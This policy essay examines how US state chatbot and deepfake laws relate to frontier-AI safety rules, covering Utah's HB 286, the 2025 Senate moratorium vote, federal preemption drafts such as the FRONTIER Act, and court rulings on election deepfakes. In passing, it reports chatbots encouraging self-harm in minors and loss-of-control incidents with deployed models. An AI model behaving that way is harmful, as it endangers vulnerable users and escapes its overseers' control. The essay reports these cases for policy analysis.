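An enforcement office set up for one subject can also take on others. A 2024 Utah law required companies to disclose when people were dealing with generative AI and created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. By 2026 that office was helping a legislator draft a bill on sexual deepfakes (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*). HB 286 would have required the office to receive reports of frontier incidents and send the legislature yearly recommendations for changing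 the law.

Harm-specific laws can prepare regulators for frontier rules only if the same office handles both. In California, chatbot companies will report to the Office of Suicide Prevention and frontier developers to the Office of Emergency Services, so neither office will learn much from the other's reports.

Legislators could also extend a duty from one subject to another. HB 286, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), would have required a public safety plan from every large developer, and a child protection plan from those whose chatbots had at least a million monthly users and were likely to attract minors. All seven elements of the child protection plan, such as outside assessments and incident response, have a counterpart in the public safety plan. The public safety plan would also have had to cover the security of model weights, reviews before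 release and the risks of using a model inside the company.

One reporting duty in Utah's bill covered both chatbot harm to children and catastrophic risk. A developer would have had to tell the state within 15 days if its chatbot treated a child in a way that would count as intentionally or recklessly causing injury or severe distress if a human did it. The same deadline applied to a loss of control that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, even if nobody was hurt. California's SB 53 doesn't require a report in that second case, so Utah's bill was stricter and might have covered an incident like the Hugging Face break-in.

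But HB 286 developed in the opposite direction. Fiefia started with duties very similar to those in California's frontier law and wrote a version for children. HB 286 shows that one bill can include both kinds of duty, but not that a chatbot law leads to a frontier law.

### Parents who campaign for frontier laws

There is better evidence that families' groups join wider coalitions. According to the Tech Oversight Project (2025), which published the letter, more than 150 parents wrote to Governor Hochul on 12 December 2025 to ask her to sign New York's RAISE Act as the legislature had passed it. Some of them had lost children to what they considered the harms of chatbots and social media.

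The parents argued that technology companies had known social media was harming young people and had chosen to do nothing, and that the RAISE Act would keep New York from repeating the mistake. Their examples of a "catastrophic failure mode" included both a model that encourages self-harm in minors and one that helps make bioweapons. The RAISE Act probably would not have applied to a chatbot that endangered one child, because it dealt with harm on a much larger scale. The parents were using their standing to support a bill that did little for their own cause. Hochul signed it a week later on condition that legislators rewrite it, so the parents got a different law from the one they had asked for.

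Attempts to preempt state law give parents and frontier advocates a more practical reason to work together. The discussion draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 would have blocked state laws on the "development" of AI models for three years. They said the clause was narrowly aimed at frontier safety, but Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* warned that it could also override some child-safety laws. If a clause threatens both kinds of law, both groups have the same interest in defeating it. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the freeze, Broadband Breakfast reports.

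### The 99 to 1 vote

The best evidence for this view is the Senate's vote on 1 July 2025 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from President Trump's budget bill. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, had suggested a moratorium on state AI laws in May. Republicans first put a ten-year ban in the bill, then changed it so that states that kept regulating AI would lose federal subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports these events.

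Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that the moratorium would undermine state laws protecting children and performers, including Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which the music industry had backed. In the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed to compromise on a five-year moratorium that would exempt state laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. According to PYMNTS, the exemption covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate" burden on AI systems.

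Blackburn announced her support on Sunday and withdrew it late on Monday. She joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in an amendment to remove the provision. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 after four in the morning. Cruz voted for it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it.

Blackburn's change of mind was probably decisive. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if she had not backed out. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, who opposed the moratorium, also thought it had looked likely to survive hours earlier. Republicans held 53 seats, so Democrats needed four Republican votes to remove the provision, and Blackburn's support would have made it easier for other doubtful Republicans to accept the compromise.

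Her reasons centred on children and performers. On the floor she said the states were "the ones that are protecting children in the virtual space" and were also protecting entertainers. The week before, Megan Garcia had written that a moratorium would give companies a licence to market dangerous products.

But the compromise had exempted both subjects, so concern for them can't fully explain why it collapsed. The problem was the condition attached to the exemption. Critics called its wording vague and expected many lawsuits over it, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Under that condition, a company could have claimed that any effective chatbot law imposed an undue burden. Cantwell argued that the compromise did nothing for children or consumers and would give technology companies new protection from lawsuits and state regulation, IAPP reported.

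Blackburn was willing to accept federal preemption of state AI laws, but wanted federal protections first. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* quotes her as saying that states should keep their laws until Congress passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" and a privacy law.

Other opponents had reasons that did not depend on a harm story. A majority of Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, had written to Congress against the moratorium, and state attorneys general and legislators from both parties opposed it as an intrusion on the states. The margin also overstates the Senate's support for state regulation. Once the compromise had failed, senators had little reason to defend an unpopular provision at four in the morning, and Cruz acknowledged that many of his colleagues would have preferred not to vote on it.

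All three state frontier laws came after the vote, starting with SB 53 three months later. None of them mainly concerned child safety or performers' likenesses, so the compromise would have left them exposed to the moratorium while giving chatbot and deepfake laws some protection. By the time of the vote, the moratorium was a condition on funding rather than an outright ban, and Birnbaum, Seddiq and Dennis put the broadband programme at $500 million for the whole country. California could have passed SB 53 anyway and given up its share. The vote therefore spared these states a penalty and perhaps a long court fight.

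Harm-specific laws can still lead to frontier rules in this way. Tennessee had a law to protect, which gave its senator a reason to oppose preemption, and her opposition helped preserve the ability of states that wanted to act on catastrophic risk to do so. Her opposition did not depend on believing that AI might cause a catastrophe.

### Utah's HB 286

Utah provided a more direct test of the view, because Fiefia put both kinds of duty in a single bill. He introduced HB 286 on 20 January 2026, and a House committee approved it a week later by eight votes to none, with two members absent (Utah House of Representatives, 2026).

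On the House floor, Fiefia told colleagues about a teenager named Adam, evidently Adam Raine. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reports that he said the company had rushed out its chatbot to beat a competitor and had not followed its own safety protocols. He presented this allegation as fact. It suited his purpose because it blamed Adam's death on the kind of failure that a published safety plan might prevent. Supporters outside the legislature went further and left out most of the bill's frontier content. The Utah PTA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) describes the bill almost entirely as a way to make companies think about children.

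On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent the Utah legislature a one-sentence memo in which it called HB 286 "unfixable" and opposed it categorically. The office gave no legal reason and proposed no amendment. President Trump's December executive order on state AI laws had suggested that child-safety laws would be exempt, as the law firm Mintz noted in *White House Opposes Utah AI Transparency Bill Amid Broader Federal Preemption Push* (2026), but the White House opposed HB 286 despite the bill's child protection plan.

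The bill never left the House, as PBS Utah's *What's Next for Bills That Didn't Pass the Legislature* (2026) and the legislative record both show. Broadband Breakfast incorrectly reported that it died in the Senate. The House majority leader moved to "circle" the bill, Utah's term for putting it on hold, and it never received a final vote.

An advocate at the Child First Policy Center, a Utah group that paid for billboards supporting the bill, told Axios that the memo had doomed it (*White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, 2026). But the House had circled the bill on 5 February, a week before the memo, according to the bill tracker PRIA (2026). White House officials had been urging Fiefia to drop the bill for about two weeks when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the memo on 15 February. Private pressure may therefore have stopped the bill, and the memo may have kept it from moving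 again.

House Speaker Mike Schultz separated the two subjects that Fiefia had linked. He said the House would "for sure" advance Fiefia's Companion Chatbot Safety Act, HB 438, but would keep studying HB 286 because he understood the administration's concern about states legislating on national security. HB 438 passed the House 68 to 1 but failed in the Senate on 5 March, 12 to 15 according to PRIA. Utah ended the session with neither law, although Governor Spencer Cox hoped the chatbot bill would return.

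On 23 June Fiefia won the Republican primary for a state Senate seat with 69.5 percent of the vote, beating incumbent Dan McCay. Opposing the White House on AI evidently did not turn Republican voters against him. The result can't show that they wanted a frontier law, because candidates in a state primary differ on many subjects.

### Combined bills in other states

Legislators in at least four states (Utah, Illinois, Nebraska and Tennessee) combined the two subjects in 2026, according to Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety*. The table also includes Connecticut, which passed a much broader bill.

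| State | Bill joining the two subjects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | HB 286 | No final House vote |
| Tennessee | AI Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act | Narrowed after White House comments, no frontier law |
| Nebraska | LB 1083 | No frontier law, but a separate chatbot law in April |
| Illinois | SB 3261 | Sent to committee in February, while a separate frontier bill became law |
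| Connecticut | SB 5 | Law, with protection for frontier whistleblowers |

In Tennessee, the child-safety provisions were meant to protect the bill from federal opposition. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that promotes frontier legislation, told a state advisory council that the bill fell within the administration's exemptions because it concerned child safety and transparency and did not regulate how companies build models. He also said that the White House had reviewed the bill and legislators had used its comments. StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026) reports that the amendments limited catastrophic risk to more extreme harms while making the protections for minors stronger and more specific.

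Illinois is the only one of the four that enacted a frontier law, and it did so without the combined bill. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026) lists no action after that bill went to a Senate committee on 18 February. The bill that passed, SB 315, has nearly the same definitions and requirements as the California and New York laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

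Connecticut's SB 5 is the one large package that passed. The state Senate approved it 32 to 4 on 21 April, and Governor Ned Lamont signed it on 27 May. According to WilmerHale's *What Companies Should Know About Connecticut's New Omnibus AI Law* (2026), it has 39 sections, on subjects including chatbots, hiring software, social media and frontier developers. The small frontier part protects employees who report dangers and forbids retaliation against them. California's law includes such protections among broader obligations, as Mondaq notes. Connecticut did not adopt California's requirement that developers publish a safety framework.

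Whistleblower protection places little burden on developers unless they punish a whistleblower, which may be why it passed. It also suited a bill that protected workers in other ways. In his signing statement, quoted in MLex's *Connecticut Gov. Lamont signs AI legislation with chatbot, employment provisions* (2026), Lamont praised the balance between protecting children and treating workers fairly.

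The bill's history does not show a steady progression from small laws to large ones. Its main author, Senator James Maroney, had tried twice before to pass AI legislation. Both times the Senate passed the bill, but it failed because Lamont, who feared that broad regulation would drive businesses away, threatened a veto. According to IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors*, a deal between the two men made passage possible in 2026, and the final text merged several proposals. The child safety provisions may have made the deal easier for Lamont to accept, but the other concessions may have done so too.

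### Whether one law carried the other

A chatbot law and a frontier law can pass in the same session without the first helping the second. Newsom signed California's frontier law, SB 53, and its chatbot law, SB 243, two weeks apart in 2025, but the bills had different authors, and SB 53's author, Scott Wiener, had been working on frontier safety since before the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death. Growing public distrust of AI companies could have helped both bills. The influence of a single issue is even harder to isolate in an omnibus bill, because legislators cast one vote on everything in it. PPC Land (2026) wrote of Connecticut's package that "no single issue drives the bill".

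The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) found from public records that Encode and the Secure AI Project registered lobbyists in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee before sponsors introduced the combined bills there. Encode also gave $10,000 to Fiefia's campaign in January, days before he introduced HB 286. The article is hostile to both groups, and the Secure AI Project replied that much of the interest came from elected officials. If the account is broadly right, groups concerned with catastrophic risk added child protection to frontier bills to win support. That is a sensible tactic, but it differs from legislators passing a chatbot law and then deciding to go further.

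A better test would compare states over time. Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington all have chatbot laws but no law requiring frontier safety plans. Most of these chatbot laws are less than a year old, and many legislatures will not meet again until 2027, so the absence of frontier laws is only weak evidence against the view so far. If the view is right, these eight states should pass frontier laws in the next few years more often than states of similar size and politics that have not regulated chatbots. The most informative cases would be those where a chatbot law's sponsor or staff then worked on the frontier bill, as Fiefia may do in the Utah Senate if his chatbot bill passes first.

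## The view that harm-specific laws replace frontier rules

Eight states have regulated chatbots without requiring safety plans from frontier developers. Advocates who think one law leads to another expect these states to go further. Others fear they will stop there, because passing a harm-specific law uses up much of the political will to regulate AI.

A legislator who has voted to protect children from chatbots can tell voters that the state has acted on AI, and few voters will ask whether the law would stop a model from helping someone build a weapon. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance warned that a weak chatbot bill in Hawaii would leave legislators feeling they had done their job. He was comparing weak and strong chatbot laws, but his reasoning applies at least as well to frontier rules, because bereaved parents will not return the next year to complain that the legislature left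 those rules out.

Kingdon similarly argued that policy windows can close because people believe they have dealt with a problem, whether or not they have. A governor can also cite narrow laws when refusing a broad one, as Newsom did when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. But he signed SB 53 a year later, so in California the narrow laws at most delayed a frontier law.

Companies may encourage the exchange. A developer that faces both kinds of bill can accept the cheaper one and ask Congress to override the rest. The trade group CCIA estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly from extra tax revenue, though Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. An industry that expects gains near that size could leave child-safety laws alone at little cost. The concession would also divide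 its opponents, because parents' groups would have less reason to defend other groups' laws once they no longer feared for their own.

The best evidence for this account is the wording of federal preemption proposals, which repeatedly set child safety apart.

### The executive order and the March framework

In his executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, President Trump told two advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The draft was not to override "otherwise lawful" state laws on child safety, data centres or a state's own purchase and use of AI.

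That exemption bound only the two advisers. The same order created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. Neither instruction exempted child safety. The Center for American Progress' *President Trump's AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat* argues that the administration promised such an exemption but did not deliver it.

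The order did not protect frontier laws. It required the Commerce Department's list to include laws that might compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. California's SB 53 consists largely of disclosure duties, so it could have been listed if officials accepted the First Amendment argument. But the order singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which is neither a child-safety law nor a frontier law.

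The White House followed with a legislative framework on 20 March 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the framework would bar states from regulating AI development, which the administration called "an inherently interstate phenomenon". It would also bar them from unduly burdening lawful uses of AI or punishing developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. It would not preempt generally applicable child-protection laws, including laws against AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

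If the exemption covers only generally applicable laws, it is much narrower than the executive order's phrase "child safety protections" suggests. A ban on child abuse images applies to everyone, whatever tool they use. SB 243 applies only to companies that operate chatbots, so a company could argue that the exemption does not cover it. A company could also object that Adam's Law, which restricts what a chatbot may remember about a child, regulates how the company builds its product.

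### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

The discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would instead let states keep regulating how AI is used but bar them for three years from regulating how companies build it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The federal transparency and audit duties would expire along with the freeze unless Congress renewed them. Roll Call reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

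The bill that followed in July was more precise. Its text, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would stop a state from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas:

- disclosure of a developer's policies, test results or model characteristics that relate to catastrophic risk;
- outside audits and verification concerned with catastrophic risk, including any duty to give auditors access to model weights or training data;
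- reports to government about incidents, such as the theft of model weights or the loss of control over a deployed model.

Under Section 9(c), states may still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers and govern their own agencies' use of AI. They may also regulate the companies and people who use AI systems, as long as they do not impose duties on developers concerning a model's development, training, evaluation or release.

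States may also protect minors from harm caused by AI, without that condition. The clause mentions sexual content, self-harm, age verification and parental controls, all of which feature in chatbot laws. A state could therefore apparently require a developer to test a model for its effects on children before release, but not to publish the results of tests on whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The child protection plan in Utah's HB 286 would have been allowed, but its public safety plan would have been barred.

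The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers existing laws. California could argue that duties it imposed in 2025 are not new. However, the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the clause as "aimed at" state frontier-safety statutes and cites SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples. Those three laws would probably lose their main provisions. The whistleblower protections in the California and Illinois laws fall outside the three areas and would probably survive, as would Connecticut's.

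Laws on sexual and election deepfakes would also survive, because they do not address catastrophic risk and most of their duties fall on the people who make or share the images. The outcome is less clear for a chatbot provision in SB 243 that requires companies to report every year on users in crisis, including adults. Section 9 covers reports of "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without limiting them to catastrophic ones, and the clause on minors would not protect the duty to report on adults. A company that builds its own model might claim that the federal law freed it from that duty, although a state could answer that it was regulating the chatbot's use.

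As worded, section 9 would also spare some of the strictest frontier rules yet proposed, such as SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its ban on releasing dangerous models, because these are not disclosure, audit or incident-reporting requirements. A judge might still infer that Congress had left no room for such rules, but the express clause would override the milder laws that states have passed and still let states pass stricter ones, which they have so far failed to do.

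| Proposal | State laws it would spare | State laws it would override |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order's instructions for a federal bill, December 2025 | Child safety, data centres, state procurement | Others in conflict with a minimally burdensome policy |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Generally applicable child-protection laws | Laws on AI development, undue burdens on lawful use |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on the use of AI | Laws on how companies build models, for three years |
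| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | AI-specific protections for minors, laws on users and deployers, general laws, procurement | Developers' duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Also frontier laws that protect more than the federal one | Weaker frontier laws |

### What a floor would change

Trahan released an outline on 19 November that would turn section 9(b) into what she calls "floor preemption". She had not published the full text by the end of that month.

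A floor would preserve less of the existing frontier laws than it might seem to, because the federal bill would impose more on developers than SB 53 does. As introduced, it requires annual audits, which California's law lacks, and incident reports within 72 hours instead of 15 days. It also counts a loss of control as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt. Where a federal duty is stricter, it would replace the state's version. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan wants to strengthen the federal duties further.

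The change matters more for future laws. Illinois could require more thorough audits than Congress did, or New York could use its rule-writing office to add new disclosures. Someone would have to decide which laws count as more protective. Broadband Breakfast raises this question, and the outline's supporters have yet to settle it in a bill. If a state law were stricter than the federal one on incident reports but looser on audits, courts would have to choose between comparing whole laws and comparing single provisions.

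If federal law only sets a floor, child-safety laws and strict frontier laws would both survive, so companies would gain little from accepting child-safety laws. That may be why industry prefers a single national standard, and why Obernolte's support for the new version is uncertain.

### Whether child safety was the price

The carve-outs show that politicians regard child-safety laws as harder to attack than frontier laws. The replacement view makes the stronger claim that child-safety laws helped cause the public to lose its frontier rules. The history of the FRONTIER Act suggests instead that preemption was exchanged for federal frontier rules. According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would join a bill overriding state AI laws, and Rep. Lori Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced what its Mythos model could do in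 cyberattacks. In return for preemption, she obtained a set of federal frontier rules. Her office's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) adds that state attorneys general would share in enforcing them, so that the federal government would not be "a single point of failure". A critic may think this a bad exchange, but it was an exchange over frontier AI.

Supporters of preemption did not all divide the subjects in the same way. In *An America First Federal AI Framework*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, wanted Congress to distinguish "child safety and transparency" from mandates like Colorado's. Transparency is the core of California's SB 53, so under that division a law like it would survive along with the chatbot laws, while Congress would preempt Colorado's discrimination law.

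Child safety was not always exempt from preemption, either. In November 2025 House Republicans released a version of the Kids Online Safety Act that would have blocked states from enacting or enforcing related laws, which alarmed parents' groups (The Washington Times, 2025). By the following June the same Republicans appeared to have made substantial concessions on preemption, according to *US House child safety plan shows movement on preemption, 'knowledge'* (Whitford, 2026). Parents and their allies seem to have won their exemption by fighting for it, which would not have been necessary if companies had been eager to offer it as a decoy.

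The danger to frontier rules comes once the exemption is secure. On 30 June 2025 Senator Blackburn abandoned a compromise on preemption because critics doubted that its exemption for children would hold. The 203 state lawmakers who opposed the June 2026 draft predicted that the industry would "weaponize" the clause in court. People who distrust an exemption have a reason to oppose the whole bill, and their opposition also protects frontier laws. Section 9(c) is much better drafted than the 2025 compromise, so it gives child-safety advocates less reason to stay in the coalition, which makes it a greater threat to state frontier laws.

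Blackburn's own alternative would keep more than child-safety laws. According to IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*, Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen expects the proposal's clause preserving "generally applicable" state AI laws to protect rules on bias audits, automated decisions and transparency. It is less clear whether a statute that covers only a handful of very large developers is generally applicable.

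Colorado is weaker evidence of replacement than it first appears. In 2026 the state enacted a chatbot law, and on 14 May Governor Polis signed a bill that replaced the state's broad AI Act with rules based mainly on notice. The privacy group EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". But xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the old act, and Polis had long wanted to weaken it, so the legislature had reason enough to cut it back without the chatbot law. The old act also dealt with discrimination, not frontier models.

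### Experiments on competing risks

Researchers can directly test whether attention to one AI risk reduces attention to another. Most of the public argument has been about whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from harms already happening, as critics of the 2023 extinction statement complained, rather than the reverse. In survey experiments published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed participants news headlines about AI, some of which warned of catastrophe. The warnings made people more worried about catastrophic risk but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

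This result weakens the general idea that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI. It does not show that reading about immediate harms reduces concern about extinction, which the replacement view requires. Participants who already care most about immediate harms may keep caring about them whatever else they read, while concern about extinction could be easier to displace.

Even a test of the reverse would miss part of the claim if it used only harm stories, which may raise concern about AI of every kind. On the replacement view, passing a law calms people. A better experiment would therefore tell some voters that their state had just regulated chatbots, tell others nothing, and ask both groups whether the state should now regulate the most powerful models. Legislators and their staff would be better participants than voters, since they decide what gets a hearing. They also have limited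 time, which surveys cannot reproduce, so a committee chair who is equally worried about two problems may be able to take up only one bill.

### Replies, and a way to tell the difference

So far, demand for AI regulation shows little sign of fading. In September 2026, after a wave of narrow state laws, most Americans still thought AI was developing too fast. All three state frontier laws were signed during the ten months when chatbot laws began to spread. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, Congress has considered bills on chatbots, elections and financial scams alongside broader frameworks. Lau and colleagues mention that in the weeks after the midterms, the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for mandatory incident reporting and a government power to halt dangerous models.

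Some legislators also work on both subjects. Senator Hawley sponsored the GUARD Act on chatbots and later a bill that would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue. Fiefia wrote Utah's frontier bill and its chatbot bill in one session and, according to Keith, plans to reintroduce the frontier proposal in the next. These legislators plainly don't think one law is enough. But they are enthusiasts, and if harm-specific laws do reduce support for frontier rules, the drop would show up among the colleagues whose votes they need.

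Legislators amended Tennessee's combined bill after White House comments, and its protections for minors grew stronger as its frontier part shrank. This is something like replacement within a single bill. But the White House had its own objections to frontier rules, so the child-safety provisions may have kept the bill alive, and the frontier part might have fared no better alone.

Most of the record fits a simpler explanation, that frontier rules are harder to pass because they are complicated and costly to powerful companies. If that is the whole explanation, a frontier bill should do about as badly in a state with a chatbot law as in a similar state without one. If narrower laws do replace frontier rules, hearings, cosponsors and votes for frontier bills should fall within a state after it passes a narrower law. Simply comparing states would hide this drop, because legislatures that like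 regulating technology will tend to pass both kinds of law.

States where a chatbot bill narrowly failed, such as Utah, make a fairer comparison because they resemble the states where one narrowly passed. If Fiefia's frontier bill gets further in 2027 than similar bills do in Idaho and Nebraska, which have chatbot laws, that would slightly support the replacement view, though White House pressure on Utah could distort the comparison. The reasons opponents give for blocking frontier bills would also help test the view. Utah's House speaker held back the frontier bill on national-security grounds. If leaders in other states start to say that their chatbot law has made a frontier law unnecessary, that would be direct evidence for replacement, which is now missing.

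## Court defeats and the charge of overbreadth

A harm-specific law can do little for or against frontier rules if a court blocks its enforcement. Between October 2024 and September 2026, federal judges ruled against four state laws on election deepfakes, two of them California's. In that period, a judge let Minnesota's ban on nudification tools take effect despite a challenge from Elon Musk's xAI. The different results for the two subjects suggest a cause other than haste after a scandal, which critics blame for the defeats.

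### The civil-liberties view

The *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026) sets out the critics' case. FIRE, a nonprofit that defends free speech whatever the speaker's politics, and TechFreedom, a technology think tank, filed it in support of satirists and platforms that had sued California. The groups argue that every new medium, from the printing press to television, has frightened people in authority, and that legislators now fear AI in the same way. They wrote that California had "let fear get the better of it" and had acted "without any evidence of an existing problem". They cite a study of 78 election deepfakes by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whose title includes the claim that political misinformation "is not an AI problem".

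They also object that California "has used what must be a last resort as its first one", when a state could answer a lie with facts or teach voters to recognise fakes. Vague wording adds to the damage, because people who can't tell whether a joke is legal may not tell it.

The American Civil Liberties Union objected to the Kids Online Safety Act on free-speech grounds. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, opposes rules that push platforms to remove users' lawful posts.

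But some advocacy groups took California's side. The privacy group EPIC and the Campaign Legal Center each filed a brief defending one of the state's laws (Cyberlaw Clinic, *Clinic Represents EPIC in Election Deepfake Case*, 2025; Campaign Legal Center, *Kohls v. Bonta*, 2025).

### A parody video and California's AB 2839

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign advertisement, labelled as parody, in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice ridiculed her. Musk shared it. Governor Newsom denounced it on X, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*, written by Kohls's lawyers. On 17 September Newsom signed AB 2839, which let people sue over deceptive election deepfakes, and AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove them. Kohls sued the same day, and a federal judge blocked AB 2839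 on 2 October, as Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California* records.

AB 2839 applied for 120 days before an election and in some cases for 60 days afterwards. It covered digitally made or altered media that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record. The media also had to be "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or to undermine confidence in the result. On 29 August 2025, Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled for Kohls and two other plaintiffs (*Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)*, 2025).

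Mendez first considered whether AB 2839 was content-based, meaning that it applied to speech because of its subject or message. A limit on loudspeaker volume, for example, is not content-based because it applies regardless of the message. AB 2839 was content-based because it applied to depictions of candidates, officials and voting equipment.

A viewpoint-based rule goes further by favouring one side of an argument. AB 2839 punished fakes that harmed a candidate but not fakes that helped one. Under such a rule, a fabricated video of a senator rescuing a child would be legal, while one of the senator kicking a dog might be illegal.

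States can punish some falsehoods, such as defamation and fraud. But in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military medals and refused to treat lies in general as unprotected speech. Fraud requires a victim who relied on the lie and was harmed by it, whereas AB 2839 required only that harm be likely. The law also let anyone who received a fake sue over it, even if it had not injured them. EPIC compared the law with bans on impersonating officials but conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly".

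A content-based rule on political speech must pass strict scrutiny, which means the state has to show that the rule serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would achieve it. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections, and he noted that its legislature had cited real cases, including the Biden robocall.

The state failed the second requirement. Mendez listed less restrictive options, such as enforcing existing laws on defamation and privacy, fact-checking, and paying for public education. California's expert testified that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too quickly for corrections to work. The plaintiffs' expert answered that Community Notes, which lets users of X add corrections to posts, already worked at scale, as did X's chatbot, Grok. Mendez held that California had to show such alternatives would fail, and it had not explored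 them.

The exception for satire also failed. It applied only to satire that carried a disclaimer in text so large that it would often have filled the screen. Mendez wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke". According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, legislators, in coordination with Newsom's office, had replaced a full exemption for satire with the disclaimer requirement.

Mendez also found the law unconstitutionally vague because people could not tell what it forbade and officials could enforce it as they liked. A fake's effect on a candidate's prospects can depend on who sees it. An invented call for open borders might lose a candidate some voters and win over others. At the hearing, California's lawyer took no position on whether the Harris video broke the law.

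### Hawaii's Act 191 and overbreadth

Hawaii's Act 191 made it a crime to recklessly distribute deceptive election media. It applied from February of each election year until the general election, roughly nine months. The Babylon Bee, a satirical website that had also sued California, challenged the law with Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident who wanted to post images such as an AI-generated picture of Governor Josh Green holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels".

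On 30 January 2026, Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii permanently barred the state from enforcing the law (*Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). President Biden appointed Park and George W. Bush appointed Mendez, so the two rulings do not divide along party lines.

Park also found the law overbroad. A court can strike down a law that has some legitimate uses if the law also forbids a substantial amount of protected speech relative to those uses. Under *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the judge first works out everything the law covers, then weighs its unconstitutional applications against the rest.

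Act 191 applied to media made with "digital technology", a term it left undefined, so even a minor edit to a photograph could count. It defined distribution as conveying information "by any means", and the state's lawyer conceded that this included a private message that only one person saw. A resident who sent a friend an altered picture attacking the governor's re-election campaign could therefore have committed an offence.

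The offence also depended on a speaker's "reckless disregard of the risk" of damaging a candidate's reputation or chances of winning, though most campaigning is meant to harm a rival's prospects. Park found the standard vague because speakers had to guess how others would judge the risk, and officials could apply it according to their own views.

Hawaii's legislators had done less groundwork than California's. Park noted that the record did not show whether they had considered any examples of deepfakes affecting an election or any less restrictive alternative. The state's expert agreed that better media literacy would help people identify deepfakes but said it would cost more than a ban. Park replied that a state may not sacrifice speech for efficiency. Hawaii already had an election fraud law against knowingly publishing false information about when, where or how to vote.

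Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute welcomed the decision and, in *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (2026), called the law an "overly broad government response" to such fakes. Hawaii's attorney general was reviewing the decision, according to the partisan website Conservative Free Press (2026).

### AB 2655 and Section 230

California's other law, AB 2655, required platforms with more than a million Californian users to provide a way to report election deepfakes and to remove those they verified. It failed because it conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, not because of how a ban was worded. Section 230, a federal statute, protects online services from liability as publishers of what their users post and overrides conflicting state laws.

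Mendez ruled on 5 August 2025 that Section 230 preempted AB 2655. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) barred the state from enforcing the law against X Corp. and the video platform Rumble, and left the First Amendment claims undecided. California then agreed not to enforce it against any online service, including Facebook and YouTube. Under the court's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025), that agreement ends if an appeals court vacates the judgment.

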